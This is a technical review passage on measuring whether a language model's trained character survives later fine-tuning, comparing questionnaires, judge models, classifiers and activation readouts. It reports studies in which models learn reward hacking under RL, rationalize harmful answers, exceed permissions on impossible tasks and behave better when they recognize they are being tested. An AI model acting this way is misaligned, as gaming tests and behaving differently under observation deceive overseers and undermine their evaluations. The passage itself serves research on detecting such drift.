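Drift time is the share of training steps that pass before the probability comes within the 95% confidence interval of its highest or lowest point. A drift time of 0.1 means nearly all of the change happened in the first tenth of training.

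SFT changed the models' positions early, and the direction depended on the data. When the researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on WildChat, a set of real conversations with chatbots, the probability of a neutral answer on immigration rose by 0.38, with a drift time of 0.09. Training the same model on Alpaca, a set of synthetic instructions, barely changed neutrality but raised the probability of a supportive answer by 0.15. Neither dataset is meant to teach values, but each shift matched the most common stance in the training data. About 72% of the relevant WildChat examples were neutral, and 67% of those in Alpaca were supportive.

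Preference optimization usually had less effect. Bhatia and colleagues tested three methods (DPO, the related method SimPO, and PPO, a form of RL) on two common datasets. They conclude that this stage causes little or no drift, but their figures are more mixed. On climate change, the probability of a supportive answer rose by 0.20 with PPO and 0.27 with SimPO, which is more than SFT on Alpaca had added for immigration.

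They attribute the generally small changes to the data, because the preferred and rejected responses in common datasets tend to differ in style rather than values. To test this, they created 9,453 pairs of responses that took opposite sides. When they trained the Llama model to prefer the supportive side, DPO raised support for immigration by 0.53 and SimPO by 0.15, while PPO had no effect. PPO penalizes departures from the original model, and reducing the penalty allowed larger changes. This fits the finding in *Objective Matters* that a similar penalty nearly eliminated drift in dark triad traits.

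These results suggest that another round of SFT is riskier than ordinary preference tuning for a model with a trained character. However, Bhatia and colleagues applied SFT to base models, which had only learned to continue text. Some of the early change may have come from the models learning to answer questions at all, and a model with an established character could be harder to shift. The "neutral" category also includes balanced answers and refusals to take a side, so refusals can distort these scores as they do on questionnaires.

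### One character, several verdicts

Khursheed and colleagues compared many behaviors before and after RL that worked against a trained character. Their constitutions had five rules: avoid harm, be honest, never game an evaluation, prefer the listed cheeses and be pro-America. After character training, some models went through RL that rewarded answers to certain harmful requests. Others went through RL on programming tasks that they could pass by cheating, known as reward hacking. The original gpt-oss-20b went through the same RL for comparison.

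| Test | Effect of character training | After the rule-breaking RL |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing between cheeses | Almost always chose a listed cheese | Preference mostly survived |
| Choosing between companies | Almost always chose the American one | Preference often eroded |
| School of Reward Hacks (short writing tasks) | Less cheating than the original | Still about half as much cheating as the original after the same RL |
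| ImpossibleBench (programming tasks) | No reduction on its bug-fixing tasks | Learned to cheat |
| MASK (lying under pressure) | Little net change | Lying barely rose after RL on harmful requests, but rose in the original |
| Certain harmful requests | Fewer harmful answers | Nearly as many harmful answers as the original |

The two reward-hacking tests check whether the model follows the same rule, but their results differ. School of Reward Hacks tells the model how a program will grade its answer, for example by counting words like "grateful" in a thank-you note, and checks whether the model exploits this. ImpossibleBench alters the tests for a programming task to contradict the task's instructions, so a model can pass only by cheating. The rule-breaking RL also used programming tasks, so its effect was strongest where the test resembled the training. On one part of ImpossibleBench, cheating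 by the original model rose from 3% to 38%. A developer would conclude that much of the character had survived or that it offered no protection, depending on whether they ran only the writing tasks or only the programming tasks.

The same gap appeared when the researchers tried to protect the character. During some of the RL on programming tasks, they also rewarded good answers to questions about the constitution, including questions about not gaming a metric. The models received these rewards but cheated no less on the programming tasks.

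In the MASK result, the character-trained models avoided an increase in lying seen in the original model. This says little about retention, because character training had produced hardly any gain to retain. RL on programming tasks did raise lying in one of the two character-trained models tested, and so did RL on ordinary bug-fixing tasks that the researchers had not made easy to cheat on. In a separate test of harmful actions by AI agents, every model did worse after RL on harmful requests.

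Character training also slowed the effect of RL on how models answered harmful requests. Halfway through RL, the character-trained models gave harmful answers to 60% of the test requests, against 82% for the original model. A model trained on a constitution without the rule against harm learned to give harmful answers about as slowly, so something else about the training must account for the delay. Even a real difference between models can therefore be a poor measure of the trait that a researcher has in mind.

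By the end of this RL, the models gave harmful answers at similar rates but reasoned differently beforehand. In 92% of the character-trained models' harmful answers, the reasoning included an argument that the rules did not apply, compared with 34% for the model without character training. One such argument was that a weapon was small. The constitution still influenced what the character-trained models wrote, but it no longer prevented the harmful answer. Putting the constitution back into the instructions did not restore refusals, so forgetting the rules could not alone explain the harmful answers. A test that scored only the answers would have missed this difference in reasoning.

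All these results come from one 20-billion-parameter model. The RL was also deliberately artificial, since it rewarded rule-breaking far more directly than a developer would. The contrast between tests is more likely to carry over to other models than the exact rates are.

### How three studies measured persistence

Jagadeesh and colleagues defined a trait's persistence differently, by how far a model's scores fell under pressure. Besides the fine-tuning on bad medical advice, they used a system prompt that told the model to act as a careless medical adviser. Across five health tests, this prompt lowered the average score of a comparison model, which had received the same amount of ordinary RL, from 0.395 to 0.144. The score of the model trained on beneficial traits fell less, from 0.455 to about 0.336. A prompt asking for careful advice raised both models' scores by similar amounts, so the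 model trained on beneficial traits had not simply stopped responding to instructions.

Their fine-tuning results also depended on the test. On one health test that was close to the harmful training data, the model with beneficial traits lost 0.31 points, while the comparison model in this experiment, which had not been through any RL, lost 0.35. The two models differed much more on tests unrelated to health. Like Khursheed and colleagues, they found that earlier training gave little protection against the exact behavior that later training taught, but more against its spread.

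OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) measured persistence by comparing models with different training histories. During midtraining, the stage between pretraining and fine-tuning, one model trained on stories about well-behaved AI systems and a second on stories about badly behaved ones. A third skipped this stage. All three then went through the same SFT and RL on reasoning tasks. If the stories had a lasting effect, the first two models should still differ.

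The models differed on multiple-choice questions about situations like those in the stories. On open-ended chat tests the gap mostly disappeared, and on one of them the model trained on stories of bad behavior did better. On tests of AI agents, the three models' average scores did not differ significantly. All three had identical later training, so this design includes the correction that R lacks.

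*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) tested which of two motives guided a model's choices. The models chose ships for a fictional trading company. Midtraining documents taught one model to follow a charter of rules and another to maximize profit. The researchers then trained both on 8,192 examples in which the charter and the profit motive led to the same choice, and tested them on cases where the two conflicted.

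The model trained on the charter followed it in 90% of these cases. When the researchers replaced 164 of the 8,192 examples, or 2%, with ones that favored profit over the charter, the rate fell to 13%. Yet in conversation, the two versions' answers showed about equal knowledge of the charter and were about equally likely to state a preference for following rules over making a profit. A test using cases where the charter and profit favor the same choice could not have detected the change either, because both versions would make that choice.

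Baines and colleagues also varied how much more the charter's choice cost. The first version kept following the charter as the price rose, but the second abandoned it more often. Raising the cost shows how strongly a model holds a preference, which a single choice does not. Two checkpoints might both follow the charter when its choice costs 10% more, but differ when it costs twice as much.

These definitions can lead to different conclusions about the same model. A model could lose little under a harmful prompt and still be no better than one without the character training. It could also lose most of what it had gained and still be clearly better than such a model.

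### An unchanged average can hide different mistakes

Most of these results are averages over many questions. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (Huang and Cai, 2026) examines individual questions across 741 checkpoints from 30 open models, from early pretraining to release. Sycophancy here means changing an answer to please a user who has given no new evidence.

Each test begins with a short account of something a person did. In one, the narrator gives peanut cookies to a friend who has a deadly nut allergy. The user asks whether the action was wrong or acceptable. The researchers write the model's first answer themselves so that every checkpoint starts from the same position. They run each account twice, once with each verdict. The user then disagrees, questions the answer without taking a side, or makes a neutral remark, and the model gives a second verdict.

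The neutral remark matters because models sometimes change their answers without any pressure. At one early checkpoint of OLMo-3 7B, the average chance of a change after the neutral remark was 46%. Huang and Cai therefore subtract this rate:

yielding = chance of a change after disagreement − chance of a change after the neutral remark

Averaging over all 240 accounts gives the amount of yielding. Keeping a separate score for each account gives what they call an item map. A made-up example with four questions shows how the two can differ:

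| Question | Reference checkpoint | Later checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| D | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Average | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The average has not changed, but the model now yields on the two questions where it used to stand firm.

To compare real maps, Huang and Cai used an earlier checkpoint to predict which questions a released model would yield on. They first made a prediction from the earlier checkpoint's answers without pressure, then added its item map and measured how much the error fell:

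share of error removed = 1 − (error with the map / error without it)

A value of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means the map added nothing. The researchers calculated this on questions they had not used to fit the prediction.

Most models already yielded substantially on average before post-training, the stage that turns a base model into an assistant. Across 29 models, this average changed by a median of 0.11 during post-training, sometimes up and sometimes down. The questions on which a model yielded changed far more. The base model's map of yielding across questions usually removed almost none of the error in predicting the final map (a median of 0.03). In most of the models that went through both SFT and DPO, the checkpoint after SFT predicted part of the final map, and the checkpoint after DPO predicted most of it. RL after DPO usually changed the map little.

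Models with the same base but different post-training had different weaknesses. On the peanut account, one model's chance of changing its verdict rose from 12% to 94% with disagreement. For another model built on the same Llama base, it rose only from 49% to 60%.

For the 70-billion-parameter Tülu-3, the researchers listed the 20% of questions on which the DPO checkpoint yielded most. Of these, 90% were also on the released model's list. A list from another model with the same base overlapped by 50%, and a random list would have overlapped by about 20%. A developer can therefore use an earlier checkpoint of the same model to decide which questions to examine most closely, but a related model is a much weaker guide.

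Researchers who measure retention this way need to save the score for every question, not only the average. They also need a separate noise floor for the map, because scores on single questions vary more than averages. Huang and Cai checked the stability of their maps by reversing the order of the two possible verdicts, and most of the released models they compared in detail produced similar maps in both orders.

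The score does not measure whether yielding was a mistake. The researchers planted both verdicts for every account, so in half of the cases a model that yielded gave up a verdict it should not have held. The test also allows only two verdicts, and longer conversations might reveal different weak points.

### Narrow coverage

Each probe covers a small part of a model's character, and the weak correlation between OpenAI's alignment tests suggests that results for one part don't predict the rest well. A broader measure, a combined score for seven beneficial traits, did somewhat better. Its average correlation with the other tests was 0.25, more than twice the usual figure, and its correlation with a test of factual accuracy was 0.85.

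Even successful training does not raise scores on every test. When Jagadeesh and colleagues added training for beneficial traits to a model's RL, its scores rose on 44 of 53 alignment tests that they had not used in training, with an average gain of 9.1 percentage points across all 53. Scores fell significantly on three tests, and someone who had run only one of those three would have concluded that the training made the model less aligned.

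Coverage also matters within a single constitution. In another experiment, Baines and colleagues trained models on documents about a seven-clause charter, then fine-tuned them on demonstrations of only five clauses. Models learned those five fully with or without the charter documents. On the other two, the documents raised compliance from 19% to 53% in one model and from 26% to 37% in another. A test of only the five demonstrated clauses would not show whether the documents had any effect, because fine-tuning alone was enough to teach those clauses. To find out what remains of an earlier character, researchers need to test traits that the later training did not teach.

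### When the later checkpoint recognizes the test

A model may behave better when it detects that it is being tested. Later training often makes a model more capable and may also make it better at detecting tests, which could raise the later checkpoint's score more than the earlier one's.

Suppose a model answers candidly 90% of the time when it recognizes a test and 60% of the time when it does not. If it recognizes 20% of the tests, it scores 66%. After more training, it recognizes 70% of them, but it answers candidly only 40% of the time when it does not recognize a test. Its score rises to 75%, although it has become much less candid in the situations that matter to users.

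OpenAI's reports on GPT-6 Astra show why this is difficult to rule out. The model's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, describes a test of whether a model will exceed its permissions when given a very hard or impossible task. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its usual safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. However, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that an absence of failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings, and it advises readers to consider such results together with the findings on whether the model recognizes tests. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's system card for the newer GPT-6.2 as reporting more signs that the model knew when it was being evaluated.

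One way to check is to search the model's written reasoning for remarks about tests or grading, which OpenAI calls verbalized metagaming. Researchers could count how often these remarks occur at each checkpoint. They could also compare scores on only the tests where none appear. Neither method would detect a checkpoint that recognizes tests without mentioning it.

Researchers can also try to suppress a model's recognition of tests inside the network. Anthropic did this with Claude Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026, by weakening activation patterns linked to awareness of tests and monitoring. According to *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of Anthropic's findings, the model then cooperated more with harmful requests, but its rates of deception and power-seeking changed little. Recognizing tests may therefore distort some scores much more than others, and a correction that works for one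 trait may not work for another. The intervention could also have changed something besides recognition.

A more direct approach is to use material that does not look like a test. Sixteen of Jagadeesh and colleagues' 53 tests were based on real use of OpenAI's products, with privacy protections. The model with beneficial traits did better than the comparison model on 14 of the 16, so its advantage was not limited to artificial tests. Its average gain was 3.6 percentage points on these tests, compared with 9.1 on the full set. Recognizing tests may have inflated some of the other scores, but the tests based on real use also covered different behaviors, so the two averages are not directly comparable. Running the same tasks in both artificial and realistic forms at each checkpoint would help separate these explanations.

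## Trait scores given by a judge model

Many behavioral tests produce free text, and testing a full set of checkpoints can produce more than people have time to read, so researchers often have a judge model rate it. The scores then depend on the judge, which has its own biases and may change between measurements.

### How a judge scores a checkpoint

The basic procedure has five steps:

1. Researchers write a fixed set of prompts that give the trait a chance to appear. For candor, these might be flawed business plans and weak poems.
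2. Each checkpoint answers every prompt several times, with the same sampling settings.
3. The researchers write a rubric, which defines the trait and sets out a numeric scale.
4. The judge receives the rubric, one prompt and one response, and returns a number.
5. The researchers average the numbers for each checkpoint and subtract the reference checkpoint's average from the later one's.

The rubrics in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* are typical. The judge, GPT-4.1-mini, rated a trait in each response from 0 (absent) to 100 (strongly present), or marked the response as a refusal. In a separate request, it scored coherence on the same scale, so that garbled text would not be mistaken for evidence of a trait.

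Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, made the number itself more stable. They asked GPT-4o-mini for a score from 1 to 100, but used the probabilities the judge gave to the possible scores instead of the single score it would have printed:

score = sum of (number × its probability) / sum of the probabilities

If the judge gives 75 a probability of 0.4, 80 a probability of 0.3 and 70 a probability of 0.2, the score is (30 + 24 + 14) / 0.9, or about 75.6.

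A judge can also compare two responses and choose the one that shows more of the trait. It then doesn't have to decide whether a response deserves 60 or 65, but the result only measures one response relative to the other. If a later checkpoint beats the reference checkpoint in half of the comparisons for candor, the two are about equally candid, but both could be evasive.

The third approach replaces the judge and its rubric with a classifier, usually a much smaller model trained on labeled examples to recognize which persona wrote a text. The classifier takes little compute to run and always gives the same text the same label. However, it can recognize only the personas in its training data, and it can't be relied on for kinds of text it wasn't trained on.

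### Traits passed down through repeated training

Roe and colleagues used single-response scores to follow seven traits through repeated training, including sycophancy, hopelessness, a mystical manner they call "bliss" and a superstitious optimism they call "lucky". They first fine-tuned a seed model to show one trait. That model wrote the training data for the next model, which wrote the data for the one after it, and so on. At each cycle the judge scored answers to 12 prompts chosen to bring out the trait. They counted a trait as amplified only if its score rose at least 15 points above the seed model's in the fourth cycle or later, a threshold meant to exceed the noise between runs.

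Under supervised fine-tuning, the traits mostly decayed or held steady. With 250 or 1,000 new examples per cycle, the bliss score stayed roughly level, in some runs for 20 cycles. Amplification was rare and sensitive to small changes in the setup. The lucky trait grew in some runs that began with 24 seed examples, but with 26 it fell almost to zero by the sixth cycle. When the researchers repeated runs that had shown amplification, using new random seeds, it recurred in 43 of 170 repeats that kept the original seed model and in 1 of 170 that retrained it. A rise or fall in scores in a single run is therefore weak evidence of what a training method usually does.

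Most of these SFT runs restarted from the original model at every cycle, so only the data carried the trait forward. They show how well a trait survives copying, not whether a model's weights keep it through training on something else. The preference-training experiments come closer to a retention test because each cycle of DPO continued from the previous model. In these experiments, the traits often grew stronger, in some runs until they reached an extreme. But this training rewarded the model for sounding like its predecessor and unlike the original model, so it kept reinforcing the trait, which ordinary later training would not do.

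Some of the highest trait scores came from models whose responses had broken down. One model reached nearly the maximum score for the trait "lucky" with responses that were mostly strings of lucky emojis. Its coherence score fell sharply, which exposed the problem. In the DPO runs, the average sentence became much shorter but the judge's coherence scores stayed fairly high, so a character count detected a change that the judge had largely missed.

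### Models that judge one another

Judge models differ in how they interpret traits such as kindness or candor, so *EigenBench* (Chang, Piff and colleagues, 2025) spreads the judging over a group of models. Two models answer the same scenario, and a third compares the answers against a constitution and picks one or declares a tie. The judge isn't told which models wrote the answers, and those models aren't shown the constitution. Each judge compares the pair in both orders, and if its preference reverses with the order, the comparison counts as a tie.

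A statistical model then turns the comparisons into strengths. If s(i,j) is the strength of model j in the eyes of judge i, and λ is that judge's tendency to declare ties, then:

chance that judge i prefers j to k = s(i,j) / (s(i,j) + s(i,k) + λ√(s(i,j) × s(i,k)))

From these strengths the method calculates T(i,j), roughly the chance that judge i would pick model j's answer as the best in the whole group. The final score t of each model is a weighted average of these values, and the weights are the judges' own scores:

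t(j) = sum over judges i of t(i) × T(i,j)

Suppose there are only two models, A and B, and each judges both. A gives 0.7 to itself and 0.3 to B, while B gives 0.6 to A and 0.4 to itself. The equation has one solution in which the scores add up to 1, with A at 0.67 and B at 0.33. A plain average would give A 0.65. A's score is slightly higher than that because A is rated higher than B, so its ratings count for more.

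This weighting assumes that a model that follows the constitution well is also good at recognizing when other models do. Chang and colleagues think this is likely for kindness but less likely for plain speaking. They report that the method's judgments agree closely with those of human evaluators. The method also recovered the ranking of models on GPQA, a test of science knowledge, without seeing the correct answers.

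The last step converts the scores to an Elo scale, on which a model with an average score gets 1,500:

Elo = 1500 + 400 × log10(number of models × t)

Maiya and colleagues' Elo scores rank traits within one model, whereas these rank models on one constitution.

### Side effects on other traits

*Side Effects of Character Training*, a paper listed by the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, applied EigenBench to versions of Qwen-2.5-7B that were character-trained on 11 constitutions with Maiya and colleagues' method. It scored every version on all 11 constitutions, using 200 moral dilemmas involving AI systems as scenarios, and included three commercial models as reference points.

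Training a model on a constitution raised its score on that constitution by an average of 156 Elo points, which means its underlying score t became about two and a half times as large as the original model's. The gains ranged from 241 points for sycophancy to 15 for goodness. Goodness scores also fell the most consistently when models were trained on other constitutions. All of those models scored lower on goodness than the original did, including the one trained to be loving.

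The paper's explanation is that Qwen's developers had already trained it to be helpful, honest and harmless, so its scores could rise only a little but could fall a lot. A 15-point gain is also too small to give a stable value of R, the share of a gain from training that survives.

The oddest result is that the sarcasm-trained model gained 140 points on the misalignment constitution, which describes a model that enjoys causing harm, while the model trained on that constitution gained 115. *Side Effects of Character Training* treats this as a harmful side effect of apparently innocent training, but part of the gain could come from judges that take irony literally. In one published example, which asks whether an AI should hide its growing control over a city's traffic signals, the sarcastic model begins "Oh yes!" and then mocks the idea of becoming "an autonomous traffic dictator". A literal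 reader would take this as consent rather than an ironic objection. Human ratings of the same replies, or a task in which the model has to act, would help settle which reading is right. The same link between sarcasm and misalignment scores did not appear when the original model was only told to be sarcastic.

The paper also scored checkpoints saved during training on the "loving" constitution. Much of the gain appeared early in the DPO stage, and some intermediate checkpoints matched or beat the one at the end of that stage. The final stage, in which the model trains on its own reflections, produced the highest score. Scores for other traits changed too, and goodness fell as the model became more loving. Because these checkpoints all come from the training that forms the character, they don't measure whether it survives later fine-tuning. But the drop in goodness is a reason for retention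 tests to include traits that nobody meant to change.

A further experiment, which more closely resembles later training that goes wrong, scored three versions of a larger Qwen model that other researchers had fine-tuned on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous advice about extreme sports. Misalignment scores rose by nearly the same amount in all three. Sarcasm scores also rose, and goodness scores fell.

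In EigenBench, the models being scored are also the judges, so adding a checkpoint changes the panel. Running all the checkpoints in one group avoids comparing scores from different panels. The paper acknowledges that its weighting of judges is doubtful for undesirable traits, because a badly misaligned model may not be a good judge of anything.

### A classifier that worked in chat but not in emails

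Maiya and colleagues trained classifiers to identify which of the 11 personas had written a response. They reported the results as macro-F1. For each persona, precision is the share of texts given that label that really came from that persona, and recall is the share of the persona's texts that received the label. Then:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores of all personas with equal weight. A perfect classifier scores 1, and guessing at random among 11 personas would score about 0.09.

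A replication with ten of the personas came close to the original chat results, scoring 0.94 for Llama (originally 0.95), 0.86 for Qwen (originally 0.86) and 0.91 for Gemma (originally 0.95). The replication then tested the same models on office-style tasks, which had a long system prompt and simulated tools and ended with the model sending an email. On the text of those emails, the same classifiers scored only 0.29 to 0.55.

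The weights had not changed between the two tests, so the result is not drift in the sense used here. The models may have dropped their characters while working as agents, or they may have kept them and the classifiers, which were trained on chat responses, failed to recognize a sarcastic or loving email.

The classifiers could detect some trace of character in the emails. Scores were near chance for the original models, between 0.18 and 0.26 after the first stage of character training, and between 0.29 and 0.55 after the second. So neither the training nor the classifiers failed completely, but the scores don't show how much of the remaining gap is due to each.

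Several further tests could:

- People who know the personas could try to identify them in the same emails. If they succeed where the classifier fails, the character is there and the classifier is at fault.
- Researchers could have a model write emails under explicit instructions to be sarcastic, loving and so on, and confirm by reading them that the persona shows. A classifier that misses these emails cannot give useful evidence about the others.
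- The character-trained models could write emails in an ordinary chat. If the persona is clear there but missing from the agentic emails, the task setting is suppressing it. If it is missing from both, the cause is more likely to be the email format.

The same ambiguity can arise between two checkpoints. Fine-tuning on customer-service transcripts might make a model's replies short and formulaic. A classifier trained on its earlier, chattier replies could then classify the model's character as lost, even though a human reader would still recognize it.

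### Length, position and the choice of judge

A judge model with a rubric has more general knowledge than a small classifier, but features unrelated to the trait also affect its scores. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) tested eight judges on answers that people had already compared. The judges were four Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters and four successive MiniMax releases.

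When answers were padded with harmless generic text, the measured length bias was 0.547 for the smallest Qwen3 judge and about 0.13 for the MiniMax judges. Swapping the order of the two answers reversed 32% of the smallest judge's verdicts and 12% to 15% of the MiniMax judges'. Stronger judges were less biased, but all showed some bias.

Length bias is a particular danger when measuring retention because fine-tuning often changes the length of a model's answers. Suppose training on research reports makes the answers twice as long but no more candid. A judge that favors long answers would still give them higher candor scores. If the training also made the model slightly more evasive, the two effects could cancel, leaving the score unchanged and hiding the loss of candor.

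Yang and colleagues also tried two judges from other companies, and a different model came first on each of three sets of paired answers. Asking one judge repeatedly and taking the majority verdict barely helped. Five votes instead of one raised the smallest Qwen3 judge's accuracy only from 46.3% to 48.2%, because it kept making the same mistakes. Panels of different models also did worse than they would have if the models' errors had been independent.

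The choice of judge can change a trait score a great deal. *Tracing Persona Vectors* steered a model toward "evil" in short dialogues and used two judges to score the results. The average score was about 20 out of 100 with GPT-4.1-mini and 48 with DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Each judge had also helped select the examples used to find the steering direction, so the two sets of responses were not identical, but the two directions were very similar. Scores from papers that use different judges are therefore not comparable, even when both papers use a scale from 0 to 100.

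### When the judge is updated

A developer who follows a model for a year may have to replace the judge partway through. If the score then changes, the developer can't tell from the score alone whether the model or the judge caused it, a problem Yang and colleagues call evaluator-replacement ambiguity. In their tests, moving from the 1.7-billion to the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 judge raised accuracy on the same adversarial examples from 46.3% to 61.7%. Moving from one MiniMax release to the next changed accuracy by at most 2.2 percentage points on the paired answers, and no change was statistically significant. Similar accuracy does not make two judges interchangeable, however, because they can still make different mistakes.

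Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, tested how an update changes a judge's scores by having old and new versions of three judges score the same research proposals. Any difference therefore had to come from the judge. The table gives shifts in standard deviations (SD) of the scores.

| Judge update | Change in average score | Proposals replaced in the top 30% | Pairs with tied scores |
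|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | 0.33 SD more lenient | 37% | 18% |
| Gemma 3 to 4 | 0.11 SD stricter (not significant) | 39% | 26% |
| Mistral-Small 3.1 to 3.2 | 0.45 SD more lenient | 59% | 86% |

Some of this reshuffling would occur even if the same version scored everything twice, but the Mistral result is much too large to explain that way. The new version gave 93% of the proposals the same score. It still wrote specific comments about each one, so someone who read only its explanations would not have noticed the problem. In a retention test, a judge like this would give both checkpoints almost identical averages, so any trait would appear perfectly preserved. The same version could still tell good work from bad when it reviewed code, so researchers have to check a judge on the kind of text they want it to score.

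### Which judge errors cancel out

A judge doesn't have to be perfect to detect drift. Kaplan argues that its biases cancel in a before-and-after comparison as long as they stay the same. This is true of a judge that always scores five points too high. A judge that overlooks some cases behaves differently. Let h be the true share of harmful answers, s the share of harmful answers that the judge labels harmful, and f the share of harmless answers that it labels harmful by mistake. Then:

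measured share = f + (s − f) × h

Subtracting one checkpoint's measured share from another's cancels the constant f term, but the true change is still multiplied by (s − f). Here s is the fraction of answers with the trait that the judge labels correctly, and f is the fraction of answers without the trait that it labels as having it. In one of Kaplan's checks, the judge labeled 77% of the known harmful medical answers harmful and none of the correct ones. With that judge, a true rise of 20 percentage points would be measured as a rise of about 15.

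R avoids this problem because (s − f) cancels between its numerator and denominator, but only if s and f are the same at all three checkpoints. If later training makes a model's bad advice more subtle, the judge will catch less of it, and the score will improve even if the model gives bad advice just as often.

### Agreement with human readers

Researchers usually check a judge by comparing its judgments with people's. For *Tracing Persona Vectors*, two people looked at pairs of responses, and each agreed with the judge about 91% of the time (109 of 120 pairs and 173 of 190). Agreement was lowest for humor. In every pair, the judge had scored one response below 20 and the other above 70. The check therefore shows that the judge can distinguish obvious cases, but it doesn't test the middle of the scale, where a model that has lost part of a trait would probably score.

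Kaplan's check included less clear-cut replies, but only 60 of them. When a reply took a clear position, the judge agreed with the reviewers 96% of the time. It did worse on replies that misunderstood the question, because it assigned them a position anyway. One of the two reviewers was also an AI system, and the human reviewer labeled only 20 replies. Agreement can be much weaker. In a 25-model study discussed later, human and judge scores correlated at 0.51.

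It makes sense to check that a judge model's ratings are consistent before comparing them with people's ratings. In *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, Choi, Park and colleagues (2026) propose testing whether the ratings stay consistent when typos, line breaks or synonyms are added to the judge's instructions. They also point out that judges use scales differently. One may use all five points and another only the top three, so a half-point drop that is minor for the first judge could be large for the second.

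### Keeping scores comparable

The simplest protection is to freeze the judge by keeping the same model version, rubric and settings for every checkpoint. A frozen judge can be very consistent. Kaplan's judge gave the same label to 98.5% of 600 replies when it scored them a second time. Freezing is easier with an open model, whose weights researchers can save, than with a commercial one that its provider may alter or withdraw.

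Even a frozen judge can become less accurate, though. *PromptOps* (2026) calls this "judge drift": the frozen judge agrees less with people because the cases it scores have changed. Further training can cause this, since the later checkpoint may write in a style that the judge scores less accurately.

If researchers have to replace the judge, they should use the new one to score both the old and new responses, so they need to save every response, not only its score. Converting old scores with a formula takes less computation, but Zhang and Yang found that it works only when the new judge is uniformly stricter or more lenient. If the new judge ranks responses differently, no formula can recover the new order from the old scores. If it gives nearly everything the same score, the new judge is useless for the task. They estimate that about 200 test calls are enough to tell which of these three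 changes has occurred.

Human anchors help separate a change in the judge from a change in the model. *Who Drifted* (2026) describes them as a fixed set of items that people labeled in advance. If the judge's scores for these items change, the judge has changed. If the anchor scores stay the same while the checkpoint's scores fall, the model is the more likely cause.

Anchors taken only from the reference checkpoint would not reveal that the judge misreads the later one, so people should label some responses from every checkpoint, including middling ones. Relying on clear-cut examples is risky. In Zhang and Yang's results, the new Gemma judge was 0.30 SD stricter on the anchors, half of which they had picked as clearly sound or clearly flawed, but only 0.11 SD stricter on the wider pool.

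Researchers should hide which checkpoint produced each response from both the judge model and any human raters. They can remove the labels, mix the responses together and, when comparing pairs, show each pair in both orders. This keeps raters from expecting a response to be worse because it came from the later checkpoint. Differences in length and style will still be visible, so it also helps to compare responses of similar length and check whether the gap between checkpoints remains.

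## Readouts from internal activations

Judge models and classifiers score what a model writes, so a change in writing style can distort their results. Researchers with access to a model's weights can measure its activations instead. Some of these measurements don't require the model to write anything, so they take little enough compute to run at every checkpoint. However, the meaning of an activation isn't obvious until researchers connect it to behavior.

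### Building a trait direction

A language model splits text into tokens and passes them through a stack of layers. After each layer, each token has a list of numbers, called a hidden state. In the models with 7 to 9 billion parameters discussed below, this list has 3,584 or 4,096 numbers. Each hidden state is a point in a space with that many dimensions, and a trait direction is an arrow in that space.

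To find a direction for candor, researchers run the model on a set of questions with system prompts that ask it to be candid, then on the same questions with prompts that ask it to be evasive. They record the activations at one layer, average each set, subtract one average from the other and scale the result to a length of 1:

d = (candid average − evasive average) / length of that difference

Because both sets use the same questions, the subtraction removes most of what the activations encode about the questions themselves.

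Researchers also have to choose which tokens to read activations from. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* averages activations over the tokens of the model's responses. It keeps only responses in which a judge model finds the intended trait, so the judge's errors can affect the direction. *Trait-Space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (Nghiem, Ho and colleagues, 2026) uses only the last token of the input, before the model starts to answer. This avoids the randomness of sampled responses, so repeating the measurement on an unchanged model should give almost exactly the same result.

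Nghiem and colleagues chose a layer by steering, which means adding a direction to the activations while the model generates text. They looked for a layer where steering strongly changed the responses without making them incoherent.

### Measuring a checkpoint along a direction

A checkpoint's position along a direction is its projection:

s = h · d

Here h is the checkpoint's average activation over a fixed set of prompts. The dot means that each number in h is multiplied by the matching number in d and the products are added up. The change from the reference checkpoint is:

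Δs = s(later) − s(reference)

For example, suppose activations have two dimensions and average (5, 3) under candid prompts and (2, −1) under evasive ones. The difference is (3, 4), and dividing it by its length, 5, gives d = (0.6, 0.8). The researchers then run each checkpoint on neutral prompts that don't mention candor.

| | Average activation | Projection | Change from reference |
|---|---|---|---|
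| Reference checkpoint | (4, 2) | 0.6 × 4 + 0.8 × 2 = 4.0 | – |
| Later checkpoint A | (3, 1) | 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.6 | −1.4 |
| Later checkpoint B | (8, −1) | 0.6 × 8 − 0.8 × 1 = 4.0 | 0 |

On the same scale, the candid prompts average 5.4 and the evasive ones 0.4, a gap of 5.0. Checkpoint A has therefore moved toward evasiveness by more than a quarter of that gap. Checkpoint B's activations have moved more than three times as far as A's, but at a right angle to the direction, so their projection onto it doesn't change.

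Projections have no natural unit. The typical size of activations differed by a factor of about 80 across the four main models that Nghiem and colleagues tested, so they divided each change by the size of the original model's average activation.

*Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) explains why fine-tuning might move a model along a trait direction. Fine-tuning changes the model's weights, which can add a nearly constant vector to the activations for every input. If that vector points along a trait direction, fine-tuning has the same effect as steering.

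*Personality Vector (2025)* offers some support. It compared a Llama model fine-tuned to have a personality with the original model prompted to have the same one. On items from the Big Five Inventory, the cosine similarity between their activations (1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles) stayed above 0.90 at every layer. This is weaker evidence than it may seem, because activations for the same text tend to be similar anyway. On math problems, the fine-tuned model's activations hardly differed from those of the original model without a personality prompt, so a readout taken only on such problems could miss a change in personality.

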